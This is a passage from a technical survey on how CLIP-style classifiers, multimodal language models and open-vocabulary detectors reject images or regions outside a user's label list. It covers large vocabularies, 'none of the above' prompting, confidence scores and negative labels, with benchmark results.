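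The list now includes the correct name for each photo, but the model labels the dog "puppy" and the wolf "canine". "Puppy" is close but wrong if the dog is an adult. "Canine" is true of the wolf, but it is a broader term that also covers dogs. A test that requires the exact name counts both labels as errors.

"Puppy" and "dog" split the softmax probability, as synonyms do on a short list. At a temperature of 0.01, the highest probability for the dog photo falls from above 99.9% to 70%.

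Similarities as close as those in the table are normal. On CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found that the median gap between an image's correct name and its closest wrong name was 0.005, so a new word often needs only a slightly better fit to become the top match.

Which words the user adds matters more than how many. *What's in a Name?* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave CLIP very large vocabularies and counted only the exact name as correct. The last column shows accuracy with the large vocabulary as a share of accuracy with the true names.

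| Images | True names only | Large vocabulary | Accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 63.4% | 24.3% (68,000 WordNet nouns) | 38% |
| Stanford Dogs, 120 breeds | 60.4% | 51.7% (68,000 WordNet nouns) | 86% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 54.1% | 20.2% (11,000 bird names) | 37% |

Suppose each added word has the same small chance q of outscoring the right name, independently of the others. After M words are added, the model keeps a share (1 − q)^M of its accuracy. From the table's figures, q is about 1 in 70,000 for ImageNet, 1 in 440,000 for the dogs and 1 in 11,000 for the birds. Most nouns, like "theorem" in the earlier example, never compete with the right name, while other bird names often do. Accuracy on the dog test barely falls, probably because its 120 breeds already include most of the words that could outscore the right name. The length of a list is therefore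 a poor guide to how much accuracy will be lost.

A large vocabulary may also hurt better models less. In *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification*, Allgeuer, Ahrens and Wermter (2024) trained a small network called NOVIC to turn CLIP vectors into nouns. It learned from text alone and needs no list of labels when classifying. They scored its answers on 272 varied photos, most of them new and never posted online. With a base-size SigLIP model, raising the number of training nouns from 11,897 to 42,919 lowered the score from 78.9% to 74.0%. With a much stronger CLIP model, the score fell only from 87.1% to 86.4%. This is the best evidence here for the every-noun argument, although the test is small and gives partial credit.

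### Systems that work without the user's list

In vocabulary-free classification, the user supplies only an image, and the system has to find a name for it. Conti, Fini and colleagues, in *Vocabulary-free Image Classification and Semantic Segmentation*, do this with a method called CaSED, which needs no training beyond CLIP's own:

1. Compare the image with 54.8 million captions, mostly from the web, and retrieve the ten closest.
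2. Extract candidate names from those ten captions with simple text processing.
3. Compute each candidate's similarity to the image, and separately its similarity to the average vector of the ten captions. Apply softmax to each set of similarities.
4. Add the two results with weights of 0.7 for the image and 0.3 for the captions, and return the candidate with the highest total.

For a wolf photo, the captions might yield "wolf", "snow" and "forest", and the last two steps would probably choose "wolf". The retrieval step removes most of the competing labels by replacing a list of every noun with a few plausible words.

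The table gives averages over ten datasets, ranging from food to satellite images. The next subsection explains the three scores.

| Source of names | Cluster accuracy | Semantic similarity | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True class names | 69.0% | 82.0 | 69.4% |
| CaSED | 43.1% | 50.4 | 17.7% |
| WordNet, about 117,000 names | 32.6% | 40.2 | 9.1% |
| English word list, about 234,000 names | 30.4% | 32.5 | 5.9% |

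CaSED scores better than both dictionaries on every measure, but still far worse than a user gets by supplying the right names. The longer dictionary also does worse than the shorter one.

A larger caption database did not always help either. On ImageNet, cluster accuracy was 43.8% with a database of 10.3 million captions containing 36,700 concepts, but 37.7% with LAION-400M, which has 413.8 million captions and 1.68 million concepts. The databases also differ in caption quality, so the number of concepts may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

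Han and colleagues narrow the vocabulary by looking at a whole collection of images at once:

1. Divide the images into K clusters of similar pictures, using vectors from a separate image model. K is the number of classes, which the user has to know or estimate.
2. Find the closest of the 68,000 nouns for each image, and count how often each noun occurs in each cluster.
3. Give each cluster one noun that is common in it, without using any noun twice. To avoid duplicates, this step also considers each image's next-closest nouns.
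4. Classify all the images again using only the K chosen nouns, form new clusters from the answers, and repeat the naming until the results stop changing.

If most photos in a cluster match "wolf" and a few match "coyote" or "canine", every photo in the cluster gets the label "wolf". This majority vote corrects mistakes that a model can't detect when it classifies each photo separately.

The clustering method raised exact-name accuracy on ImageNet from 24.3% to 31.1%, and to 32.7% when it also used captions retrieved for each image. On a 100-class subset, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 43.0%. The paper's summary reports an improvement of roughly 50% on ImageNet without labelled images, but the gain on the full dataset, from 24.3% to 32.7%, is about 35%. CLIP reached 63.4% with the true names, so the method recovers only about a fifth of the accuracy lost by using the large vocabulary.

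Both systems still choose from a finite list. *Seeing the Undefined* (2024) points out that vocabulary-free classifiers search a vast library, which in effect gives them a larger set of labels. CaSED builds a short list for each image, and Han's method builds one for each collection. Both then use ordinary classification, which always returns a name. If a user applies the K chosen nouns to a later photo of something else, that photo is unknown in the original sense. If the ten captions don't mention what an image shows, CaSED returns a wrong name. The beetle from earlier might match captions such as "look what I found in the garden" and be labelled "garden".

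### Scoring a name that is nearly right

Without a fixed list, evaluators have to decide how to score an answer like "canine" for a wolf. Exact matching is too strict, and the alternatives also have problems.

Cluster accuracy groups images by predicted name and matches the groups to the true classes, ignoring what the names mean. A system can therefore do well by calling every wolf "canine", provided it doesn't use the same name for dogs. Conti and colleagues also use semantic similarity, which is how close the predicted and true names are according to a separate text model, and word overlap, which is the number of words the names share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If the true name is "timber wolf", then "wolf" scores 1/2, the same as "timber", and "gray wolf" scores 1/3, although "wolf" and "gray wolf" can both describe the same animal.

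Han and colleagues measure distance in WordNet instead. If p is the length of the shortest path between two words, counted so that a word's path to itself is 1, and d is the depth of the hierarchy, the score is

score = −log(p / 2d) / log(2d) = 1 − log(p) / log(2d).

With a depth of 20, the exact word scores 100%, its direct parent 81% and a word seven links away 44%, so the measure gives a lot of credit to distant words. On ImageNet, CLIP with 68,000 nouns scored 57.5% on this measure and 24.3% on exact names, which means its wrong answers averaged 44%. When CLIP chose only among the true names, its wrong answers averaged 49%. The errors that the large vocabulary adds are therefore not mostly direct parents or children of the right word.

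In the NOVIC evaluation, human annotators gave each answer 1 point for a correct name for the main object, 0.8 for a correct name for a secondary object, 0.5 for a close name for the main object, 0.4 for a close name for a secondary one, and 0 for a wrong name. Scoring this way rewards vague answers. Tag2Text, a model that labels images with general tags, scored 81.4% on 1,000 Wikipedia images, while NOVIC trained on all its nouns scored 72.3%. When Allgeuer and colleagues halved the points for coarse names, Tag2Text's score fell to 62.6% and NOVIC's only to 71.3%. On a set of dog photos, Tag2Text answered "dog" 88% of the time and never named a breed.

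Declining to answer never raises any of these scores. A system that names every image will always score at least as high as one that rejects the images it can't name, so these tests don't help in judging rejection.

### Which images remain unknown

The main weakness of the every-noun argument is that users rarely want every noun. Someone sorting photos of dogs and cats still has to handle a photo of a wolf, even if the model names it correctly. With a large vocabulary, rejection becomes a check of whether the predicted noun is one of the classes the user wants.

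| Model's answer | What the user does |
| --- | --- |
| dog, puppy, husky | Accept as "dog" |
| wolf, coyote, forest | Reject |
| canine, animal, pet | Undecided, because the word covers both known and unknown classes |

The unlisted nouns then act as a large bank of negative labels, with the advantage that words such as "puppy" count in favour of "dog" instead of against it. Confusing a puppy with an adult dog no longer matters, so the 24.3% accuracy on ImageNet exaggerates the problem for this user, who only needs the answer to fall on the right side of the boundary between known and unknown classes. But labelling a wolf photo "husky" is still an open-set error, and an answer such as "canine" could mean either a dog or a wolf. The user could remove broad terms from the vocabulary, although some photos would then have no correct name.

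Nobody can list new things in advance, and Ren and colleagues point out that new diseases and new products in online shops appear constantly. A dictionary can still offer a broader name. The Velmo photo might get "scooter", which is good enough for counting vehicles but not for a shop that needs to notice an unfamiliar brand. NOVIC occasionally combined familiar words into a name it had never seen in training, such as "New Zealand willow" for a willow photographed in New Zealand, but such combinations will not produce a brand name like "Velmo" or the name of a new disease.

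Other words are in the dictionary, but the model never learned to match them with pictures (see the section on pretraining). Systems that propose their own class names have the same weakness. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that its method for labelling image regions may overlook a class if the component that proposes names doesn't recognise it.

Even with a list of every noun, an image can be unknown because it shows something outside the user's task or something the model can't name. The user can settle the first case in advance by deciding which words to accept. The second depends on the model and still needs a threshold on how well the best name fits the image.

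A user can easily test whether the large vocabulary is worth using. They run the same labelled photos, including some of unlisted classes, through the short list with a rejection score and through the large vocabulary with a lookup table. They adjust both rules to accept the same share of photos of listed classes, then compare how many photos of unlisted classes each accepts.

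## Letting a multimodal language model name the image or decline

A multimodal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, takes images as well as text and answers in writing. Unlike CLIP, it can name a photo in its own words or write "none of these" when none of the user's labels fit.

### How the model turns a photo into an answer

1. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP or SigLIP, turns the photo into a series of vectors.
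2. A connecting network converts these into image tokens, which have the same format as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words.
3. The language model receives the image tokens together with a written instruction, such as "What type of object is in this image?"
4. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The model doesn't compare the photo with "dog", "cat" and "car" separately, so it produces no similarity score for each label and no obvious number to threshold. Changing the wording of the instruction can also change which photos the model rejects.

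A user with the list dog, cat and car could ask about the wolf photo in three ways.

| Set-up | What the instruction asks | Useful answer | Likely errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list | Choose dog, cat or car | "wolf", against the instruction | "dog" |
| List with a way out | Choose dog, cat, car or none of these | "none of these" | "dog" for the wolf, or "none of these" for a real dog |
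| Free naming | Name the object | "wolf", which is not on the list | "husky" or "canine", or a faulty match to the list |

When the model names the image freely, software has to decide whether the answer belongs to a listed class. A common method is to turn the answer into a text vector and pick the nearest label. This correctly maps "puppy" to "dog", but it also maps "wolf" to "dog", so a correct answer becomes an open-set error. The user can avoid this with a cut-off on the text similarity or with a lookup table of accepted words, as in the previous section.

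### Answers that are not on the list

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, put all 1,000 ImageNet names into one prompt and told each model to answer with one of them. They also had annotators relabel 31,250 validation images, and the annotators found no ImageNet class in 1,345 of them. The study measured accuracy, but these images provide a small test of rejection. The table gives the share of answers that were not on the list.

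| Model | Photos with one listed class | Photos with no listed class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.3% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.1% | 42.5% |

Every model answered with something not on the list more often when the list lacked the correct name, but even then most answers were listed names. GPT-4o gave a listed name for 83.6% of the photos whose correct name was missing. The models were told to choose a listed name, so these figures show how they behave without permission to decline.

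Kisel and colleagues treat off-list answers as errors and replace each one with the listed name whose text vector is nearest. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. The gain comes from answers that were nearly right, such as synonyms. But the replacement harms rejection, because it gives a listed name to every photo of an unlisted class. Their results don't show this harm because they count any answer as correct when a photo has no valid label. A user who wants rejection should keep the original answer and convert it only when it clearly means a listed class.

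GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five language models that Kisel and colleagues tested, at 76.4%, but SigLIP 2 reached 84.1%. On the corrected labels the gap shrank, with GPT-4o at 82.4% and SigLIP 2 at 87.1%. Newer models may have closed the gap, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Kisel and colleagues did not test GPT-5 because of technical problems with its interface.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the number and choice of options. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the original label and three random names, 90.7% with three easily confused names, and 74.7% with all 999 other names. *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024), which challenged an earlier finding that multimodal language models classify badly, relied on multiple-choice questions, which tend to inflate scores. A rejection test with four options may inflate them just as much.

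### Offering "none of the above"

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test of whether these models can decline to answer. They removed the correct option from each question in MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, to make 820 absent-answer questions. They also made 919 questions with options taken from a different question, and 356 with a picture that didn't fit.

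A model scored on a question only if it got both the ordinary and the unsolvable version right. This measure, called dual accuracy, prevents a model from doing well by declining everything. Miyai and colleagues also repeated each question with the options rotated and required a correct answer every time. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of three rotations, independently, would pass only 73% of the questions.

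Three prompts were compared. The first gave no hint that declining was possible, the second added the option "None of the above", and the third added an instruction to answer "None of the above" if every option was incorrect. The table gives dual accuracy on the absent-answer questions, except in the first column, which gives accuracy on ordinary questions alone with a prompt designed to maximise it.

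| Model | Ordinary questions only | No hint | Extra option | Extra instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM 17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost never got both versions of a question right. Adding a "None of the above" option helped them a lot but made the larger LLaVA-NeXT much worse, because it rarely picked that option even when it was correct. Miyai and colleagues suggest this is because "None of the above" was never the right answer in its training questions. With the extra instruction, CogVLM declined too often, rejecting most of the ordinary questions too.

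Options taken from another question were easier to reject than a list missing only the right option. With no hint, GPT-4V's dual accuracy was 61.2% in the first case and 49.0% in the second. This matches the finding that near unknowns are harder to reject than far ones, since a list of related but wrong options is like offering dog, cat and car as labels for a wolf.

Miyai and colleagues then fine-tuned both LLaVA-NeXT models on about 10,000 questions, of which 20% had no correct option and another 20% were paired with the wrong picture. Dual accuracy on absent answers rose to 47.6% for the smaller model and 63.8% for the larger, higher than with the best prompt for each.

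These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The differences between prompts are still a good reason to test several wordings on the model in use.

### Getting a confidence from written text

A "none" option gives the user a yes-or-no decision. To adjust how strict the system is, the user needs a numeric score, which could come from three sources.

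**Token probabilities.** If the options have letters, the probability of each letter as the first answer token can serve as that option's score. Suppose the wolf photo gives A (dog) 60%, B (cat) 2%, C (car) 1% and D (none of these) 37%. The model would answer "dog", but a user who rejects any photo with D above 30% would reject this one. For a list of full names, the software multiplies the probabilities of each name's tokens. Kisel and colleagues describe an earlier method that scores every listed name this way and is 1,000 times slower for 1,000 classes. If the software compares only the listed names, the closed-set problem returns, because one of them always scores highest. Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

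**Agreement across samples.** The user can ask the same question ten times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the answers are "dog" six times and "none of these" four times, the model is less confident than if all ten were "dog". This takes ten times as much computation and misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

The third source is a number the model states in its answer. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) asked each model for its confidence in every listed class and in an extra class called "none of these classes". They applied softmax to all the numbers and used the largest share of any listed class as the score. If a model gives the dog photo 0.95 for "dog", 0.05 for "none" and zero for the other two classes, the share of "dog" is 2.586 / (2.586 + 1 + 1 + 1.051) = 0.46. If it gives the wolf photo 0.30 for "dog" and 0.70 for "none", the share of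 "dog" is 0.25, and a threshold of 0.35 separates the two photos.

Kim and colleagues compared this score with a CLIP model. The known classes were 200 ImageNet classes, and the unknown images came from five datasets in OpenOOD v1.5. They used a quarter of the benchmark, or 23,031 images. NINCO and SSB-Hard contain near unknowns. The last two columns cover all five datasets.

| Model | Usable answers | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, SSB-Hard | FPR95, all | AUROC, all |
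| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP (small) | 100% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 21.6% | 55.2% | 33.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 52.9% | 78.4% | 49.0% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.7% | 82.6% | 94.2% | 76.0% | 61.6% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |

GPT-4o rejected near unknowns far better than OpenCLIP did, which is the strongest evidence for using a language model for rejection. However, the results exclude every answer that didn't follow the required format, about one in seven for GPT-4o, and a working system would still have to handle those photos. The comparison also includes no method with a bank of negative labels, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would beat the best CLIP-based methods.

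Accuracy on known classes did not reliably predict how well a model rejected unknown ones. InternVL2-26B had the highest accuracy of all, 90.2%, but the second-lowest AUROC among the language models.

### When "none" turns away known images

On the plant photos from iNaturalist, InternVL2-76B had an excellent AUROC of 95.6% but the worst possible FPR95, 100%. Both figures can be correct if many photos get exactly the same score. Suppose a model answers "none" with full confidence for 6 of 100 known photos and 95 of 100 unknown ones, and gives all the others the same high score. AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 94.5%. But only 94 known photos have the high score, so a threshold that accepts 95 must also accept every photo tied at the lowest score, and therefore every unknown photo.

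An FPR95 of exactly 100% therefore means that at least 5% of the known photos scored no higher than the lowest-scoring unknown photo. InternVL2-76B probably reached 100% because it confidently declined more than 5% of the photos of listed classes. GPT-4o's lower figures imply that fewer than 5% of its known photos scored that low. When a model's scores are this coarse, FPR95 is less informative than the shares of known and unknown photos that the model accepts rather than answering "none".

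The fine-tuning experiments by Miyai and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to decline more often loses more correct answers. After training on ordinary and absent-answer questions, the larger LLaVA-NeXT correctly declined 73.9% of the time when the answer was missing and got both versions right 66.5% of the time. It therefore failed the ordinary version of 10% of the questions it had correctly declined. When the training data contained mismatched options instead, it correctly declined only 46.7% of the time but failed the ordinary version of just 3% of those questions. Some of these failures were wrong choices rather than refusals.

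None of these experiments gives a false refusal rate that would carry over to another model or list. Users can measure the rate for their own model and list by running the same photos of known classes with and without the "none" option and counting how many correct answers become refusals.

### Free naming

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets without showing them any class names. They checked whether each answer contained the true label, had a small language model judge whether it was right, and used two measures of text-vector similarity. The table compares the best score from the language-model judge in each group of datasets with the accuracy of SigLIP, which chose from the true class names.

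| Datasets | Best language model, free naming | SigLIP, true names supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects and places | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| Textures, actions and satellite images | 46.8% | 61.7% |
| Flowers, food and pets | 64.0% | 92.6% |
| Car and aircraft models | 76.7% | 69.2% |

The last row is misleading. The model that scored 76.7% was a version of LLaVA-OneVision, and none of its answers contained the true label. It may have given answers like "car" for photos labelled with a make, model and year, which the judge could accept as correct. Conti, Mancini and colleagues found that many errors were answers that were correct but too general. Prompts that asked for more specific names reduced these errors, and prompting the models to reason helped with classes that look alike.

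When the known classes are car models, a general answer such as "car" doesn't show whether the image belongs to one of them. Free naming therefore suits lists whose classes are broader than the names the model usually gives.

In this study, "open world" means only that the model can answer with any words. The study's scores, like the free-naming scores in the previous section, give no credit for declining, so they don't measure rejection.

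Kisel and colleagues compared free naming with giving the model all 1,000 names in the prompt. They matched each free answer to the nearest label. Free naming was more accurate for Qwen3-VL (68.7% against 63.9%) and LLaVA-OneVision (62.0% against 43.4%), but less accurate for GPT-4o (70.9% against 75.4%) and InternVL3.5 (59.2% against 64.1%). Listing the names in the prompt does not always help, even when the list includes the right answer for every photo.

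### Missing familiar objects

*OODBench* questions whether unknowns should be defined by category. It argues that a model trained on web data has no fixed set of categories, so nobody can verify that a class was absent from training. It instead counts an object as OOD if training probably covered it poorly, either because it isn't the main subject of its picture or because it looks unusual. The categories are familiar ones, such as people, animals and vehicles.

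The researchers took labelled objects from two collections of everyday photos and two of street scenes. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, another vision-language model, to score how well each object's name fit its image. Each model flagged an object if its name scored below a threshold or another category scored higher. Objects flagged by both models formed the hard set, and those flagged by only one formed an easier set. After a manual check, the benchmark had about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. For each object, one question asked whether the image contained it and another whether it did not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

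| Model | Ordinary objects | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The argument against categories applies to definitions based on the training data, not to the label-list definition. *OODBench* also does not test whether a model rejects unlisted classes, so a low score means the model failed to recognise something, not that it accepted an unknown.

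These failures still matter even with a "none" option, because a model that misses a small or partly hidden dog may answer "none of these" although "dog" is on the list. The drop is this large partly because the researchers used CLIP to help select the hard cases, and LLaVA-NeXT uses a CLIP image encoder.

### Wording and order

*OODBench* also tested a small prompt change that asked the models to work through the information step by step. On the hardest objects, Gemini's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. GPT-4o got worse, and its accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. The "None of the above" option had also helped one model and hurt another.

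Examples in the prompt can also bias the answer. When Kim and colleagues included a single sample response, models tended to copy it whatever the photo showed, so they included one sample for a photo of a known class and one for a photo of an unknown class. They also had to explain the "none" class in detail, because otherwise models often answered with names outside the list.

There is less evidence on the order of the options. Kisel and colleagues repeated their four-option test of GPT-4o with the options in different orders. With easily confused names, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was only ±0.22 points, so order made little difference to the average. But the right name was always among the options, and answers for individual photos can change even when the average is stable. A user can shuffle the list, ask again, and have a person check any photo whose answer changes.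 This requires a second query but also gives a rough measure of confidence.

### Combining a language model with other evidence

Kim and colleagues noticed that the models could often name an unlisted object precisely but avoided answers outside the list they were given. Their method, ReGuide, first asks the model to suggest classes that look similar to the photo and classes that are very different. It then adds these classes to the list and asks again. For a photo of an unlisted wolf, the suggestions might be "wolf", "coyote" and "teapot", so the model can pick "wolf", which counts as a rejection.

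ReGuide brought the open models close to the commercial ones and improved GPT-4o mostly on near unknowns. As with any negative labels, before the second step the user needs to remove suggestions, such as "puppy", that describe a listed class.

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses GPT-4 to generate labels for classes outside the list and CLIP to do the scoring, so the user still gets a numeric score for every photo and avoids badly formatted answers.

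If the model has never learned a name, such as "Velmo", a user can put a few labelled photos in the prompt. *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle with free naming when such examples are imperfect. The paper's method, CIRCLE, gives the examples provisional labels and repeatedly revises each label using the other examples. It did better than CLIP-style models at free naming.

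## Rejecting absent objects in detection and segmentation

An image classifier has to reject some photos, but an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, has to reject most of the regions it scores because they contain nothing on the label list. Segmentation models, which mark an object's pixels instead of drawing a box, have the same problem.

### How a detector labels regions

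An open-vocabulary detector typically works in five steps:

1. Propose regions of the photo that may contain an object, often a few hundred of them.
2. Turn each region into a vector.
3. Compare that vector with the text vectors of the label names, as CLIP does for a whole image.
4. Give the region the label with the highest score.
5. Discard boxes with low scores, and keep only one of several boxes around the same object.

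Many of these detectors reuse CLIP's text encoder, and some also use its image encoder or learn to imitate it in training.

Suppose a photo shows a dog on a lawn beside a bicycle, and the classes to detect are dog, cat and car. Most regions show grass, part of a wheel or a paw. If every region received its best-matching label, boxes marked "dog" and "car" would cover the photo. Even a rule that wrongly accepts 1% of empty regions would put at least one false box in about 95% of photos with 300 independent empty regions.

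Most detectors compare each region with a background vector as well as with the labels. A region that matches the background vector best gets no box. This vector is usually all zeros, so its similarity to any region is zero. Zero therefore acts as a fixed cut-off, and a region gets a label only if some label's similarity is above it. Training pushes the similarities of empty regions below zero.

The invented similarities below use a temperature of 0.01.

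| Region | dog | cat | car | background | Largest softmax share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0 | dog, over 99.9% |
| Grass | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0 | background, 97% |
| Bicycle | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | car, 73% |
| Wolf, from another photo | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0 | dog, 95% |

The zero vector removes the grass but not the bicycle or the wolf. It contains no information about what unlisted objects look like, so it can't match a wolf better than "dog" does. It also can't distinguish an unlisted object from empty lawn, which matters to a user who wants the system to report unfamiliar objects.

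### Seven detectors on COCO

Miller and colleagues ran their two-pass test on seven detectors, using 4,952 photos of everyday scenes from COCO, a dataset with 80 labelled classes. Every box in the second pass was an open-set error. The last column gives mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy measure for detectors, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and ranks correct boxes above false ones.

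| Detector | Background vector | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLDet | zeros | 112,923 | 21.9% | 48.5% | 40.6 |
| OVR-CNN | zeros | 190,146 | 13.0% | 42.9% | 34.7 |
| RegionCLIP | zeros | 493,940 | 9.9% | 39.4% | 44.6 |
| Detic | zeros | 495,200 | 8.1% | 42.2% | 39.1 |
| CORA | zeros | 495,200 | 8.1% | 24.7% | 31.6 |
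| ViLD | the word "background" | 1,485,600 | 7.5% | 15.4% | 46.4 |
| OV-DETR | none | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 47.3% | 43.0 |

The high error counts partly reflect how many boxes each detector is set to return. Detic and CORA made exactly 100 errors per photo, and ViLD and OV-DETR exactly 300, which suggests that they always return a fixed number of boxes. Miller and colleagues applied no minimum score, so the counts include boxes that any sensible threshold would remove.

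Precision is more informative because it takes the scores into account. With a threshold that kept 95% of its correct detections, OV-DETR would return about 15,000 correct boxes and 240,000 errors, or 48 errors per photo. VLDet, the best of the seven at this setting, would make about ten per photo. Recall here is measured against the correct detections each detector made in the first pass (13,544 to 16,011, depending on the detector), not all 36,781 annotated objects, so objects a detector never found don't lower these figures.

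Detectors did better than classifiers when the threshold was strict. At 95% precision, most detectors kept around 40% to 48% of their correct detections, while the best classifier kept 11%. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers tend to be overconfident about unknown images, whereas detectors tend to give correct boxes low scores. At that precision, VLDet and OV-DETR therefore return few open-set errors, but the correct boxes they keep cover only about a fifth of all annotated objects.

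Ranking the seven detectors by mAP or AUROC would have been misleading. ViLD had the highest mAP but the worst balance of precision and recall across all thresholds. Its AUROC was 97.0%, compared with 92.8% for VLDet, although VLDet was much better at filtering out errors. A detector that returns a huge number of very low-scoring boxes gets a high AUROC because correct detections score well above most of them.

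Depending on the detector, open-set errors were 1.8 to 11.7 times as common as confusions between listed classes, and they were harder to filter out by score. For ViLD, precision at 95% recall was 28.0% when the errors were confusions and 7.5% when they were open-set errors. A threshold tuned only on photos full of listed objects will probably be too lenient.

### Adding random negatives to a detector

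The user can add more background vectors if one is not enough. Miller and colleagues tried sets of 5 and 100 of the random strings and random vectors they had used with classifiers. The results varied by detector, for example between OV-DETR and Detic.

| Detector and added negatives | Correct detections | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OV-DETR, none | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 43.0 |
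| OV-DETR, 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 | 27.0% | 40.1 |
| OV-DETR, 100 random vectors | 14,699 | 356,380 | 18.2% | 42.6 |
| Detic, none | 14,670 | 495,200 | 8.1% | 39.1 |
| Detic, 100 random words | 14,287 | 265,373 | 11.5% | 38.8 |
| Detic, 5 random vectors | 10,070 | 6,346 | 74.5% | 30.6 |
| Detic, 100 random vectors | 371 | 0 | 100% | 0.7 |

With 100 random vectors, OV-DETR made 76% fewer errors and lost 7% of its correct detections. With random words, it made even fewer errors but lost 15% of its correct detections. OV-DETR was the only detector that started without a background vector, which may be why it had the most room to improve.

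For Detic, the same 100 vectors left 371 correct detections out of 14,670. Its precision at 95% recall was 100% because the measure includes only the detections that remain, and none of those were errors. But the detector was useless, with an mAP of 0.7. RegionCLIP and VLDet behaved similarly with random vectors. Tests of added negatives should therefore count correct detections before and after, because a detector that finds almost nothing can still have high precision.

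Adding 100 random words removed 27% of ViLD's errors, but its precision at 95% recall fell from 7.5% to 2.7%. Miller and colleagues found no feature of the architecture or training that predicted how a detector would respond. OV-DETR and ViLD, for example, both rely on CLIP's image features but responded in opposite ways, so users have to test each detector separately.

### Negative labels in training and scoring

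Random negatives are easy to obtain but unrelated to the objects a detector is likely to confuse. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) instead uses the names of things that look like the known classes as negatives. It starts from YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, and tunes it for a fixed label list with annotated photos of the known classes.

The choice of names takes three steps:

1. A language model proposes a few hundred names of objects that look similar to the known classes but are different things.
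2. CLIP compares each name with the average image vector of each known class, and the method drops names that don't look similar enough.
3. The method measures each remaining name's text similarity to its closest known label and keeps the 20 names for which this is lowest.

The second step favours look-alikes, and the third removes near-synonyms. The paper gives the second step's cut-off as a similarity of 0.5, which is well above CLIP's usual image-text similarities, so it may be a rescaled value. NegLabel's rule for classifiers picks words only because they are far from the known labels.

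YOLO-World already uses the label list to decide which parts of a photo to emphasise. It multiplies the features at each location by

weight = σ(highest similarity between the location and any label),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Locations that resemble a known class keep most of their strength, and all others fade in the same way, whether they show a wolf or a wall. During training, NegAS adds a second copy of this step that uses the 20 negative labels instead, so places that resemble a fox or a coyote stand out. The training loss for this copy counts only locations outside the annotated boxes, where every known label should score zero. The detector thus gets extra practice at giving low scores to the objects most likely to fool it. Only the learned prompt vectors change, as in CoOp, and the second copy plays no part once training ends.

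In use, each box gets the score

score = highest known-label sigmoid − highest negative-label sigmoid.

If a dog scores 0.90 for "dog" and 0.35 for "fox", and a wolf scores 0.62 for "dog" and 0.70 for "fox", subtracting the "fox" score from the "dog" score gives 0.55 for the dog and −0.08 for the wolf. A threshold on the "dog" score alone must lie between 0.62 and 0.90 to separate the two animals. The subtraction roughly doubles that gap.

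The main test used the 20 everyday classes of Pascal VOC as the known classes. The unknown objects came from COCO and the larger, more varied OpenImages, with overlapping classes removed. The results are FPR95 figures, so lower is better.

| Method | COCO | OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO-World, own score | 21.3% | 48.8% |
| YOLO-World with MCM | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| YOLO-World with NegLabel's score | 18.2% | 45.8% |
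| YOLO-World with the subtraction score | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Tuned prompts, own score | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| Tuned prompts with the subtraction score | 11.4% | 33.3% |
| Full NegAS | 9.9% | 23.3% |

MCM performed worse than the detector's own score. YOLO-World scores each label independently, as SigLIP does, and MCM's softmax discards the advantage of that independence. The subtraction score helped even without training, so a user with a sigmoid-based detector can try it with little effort.

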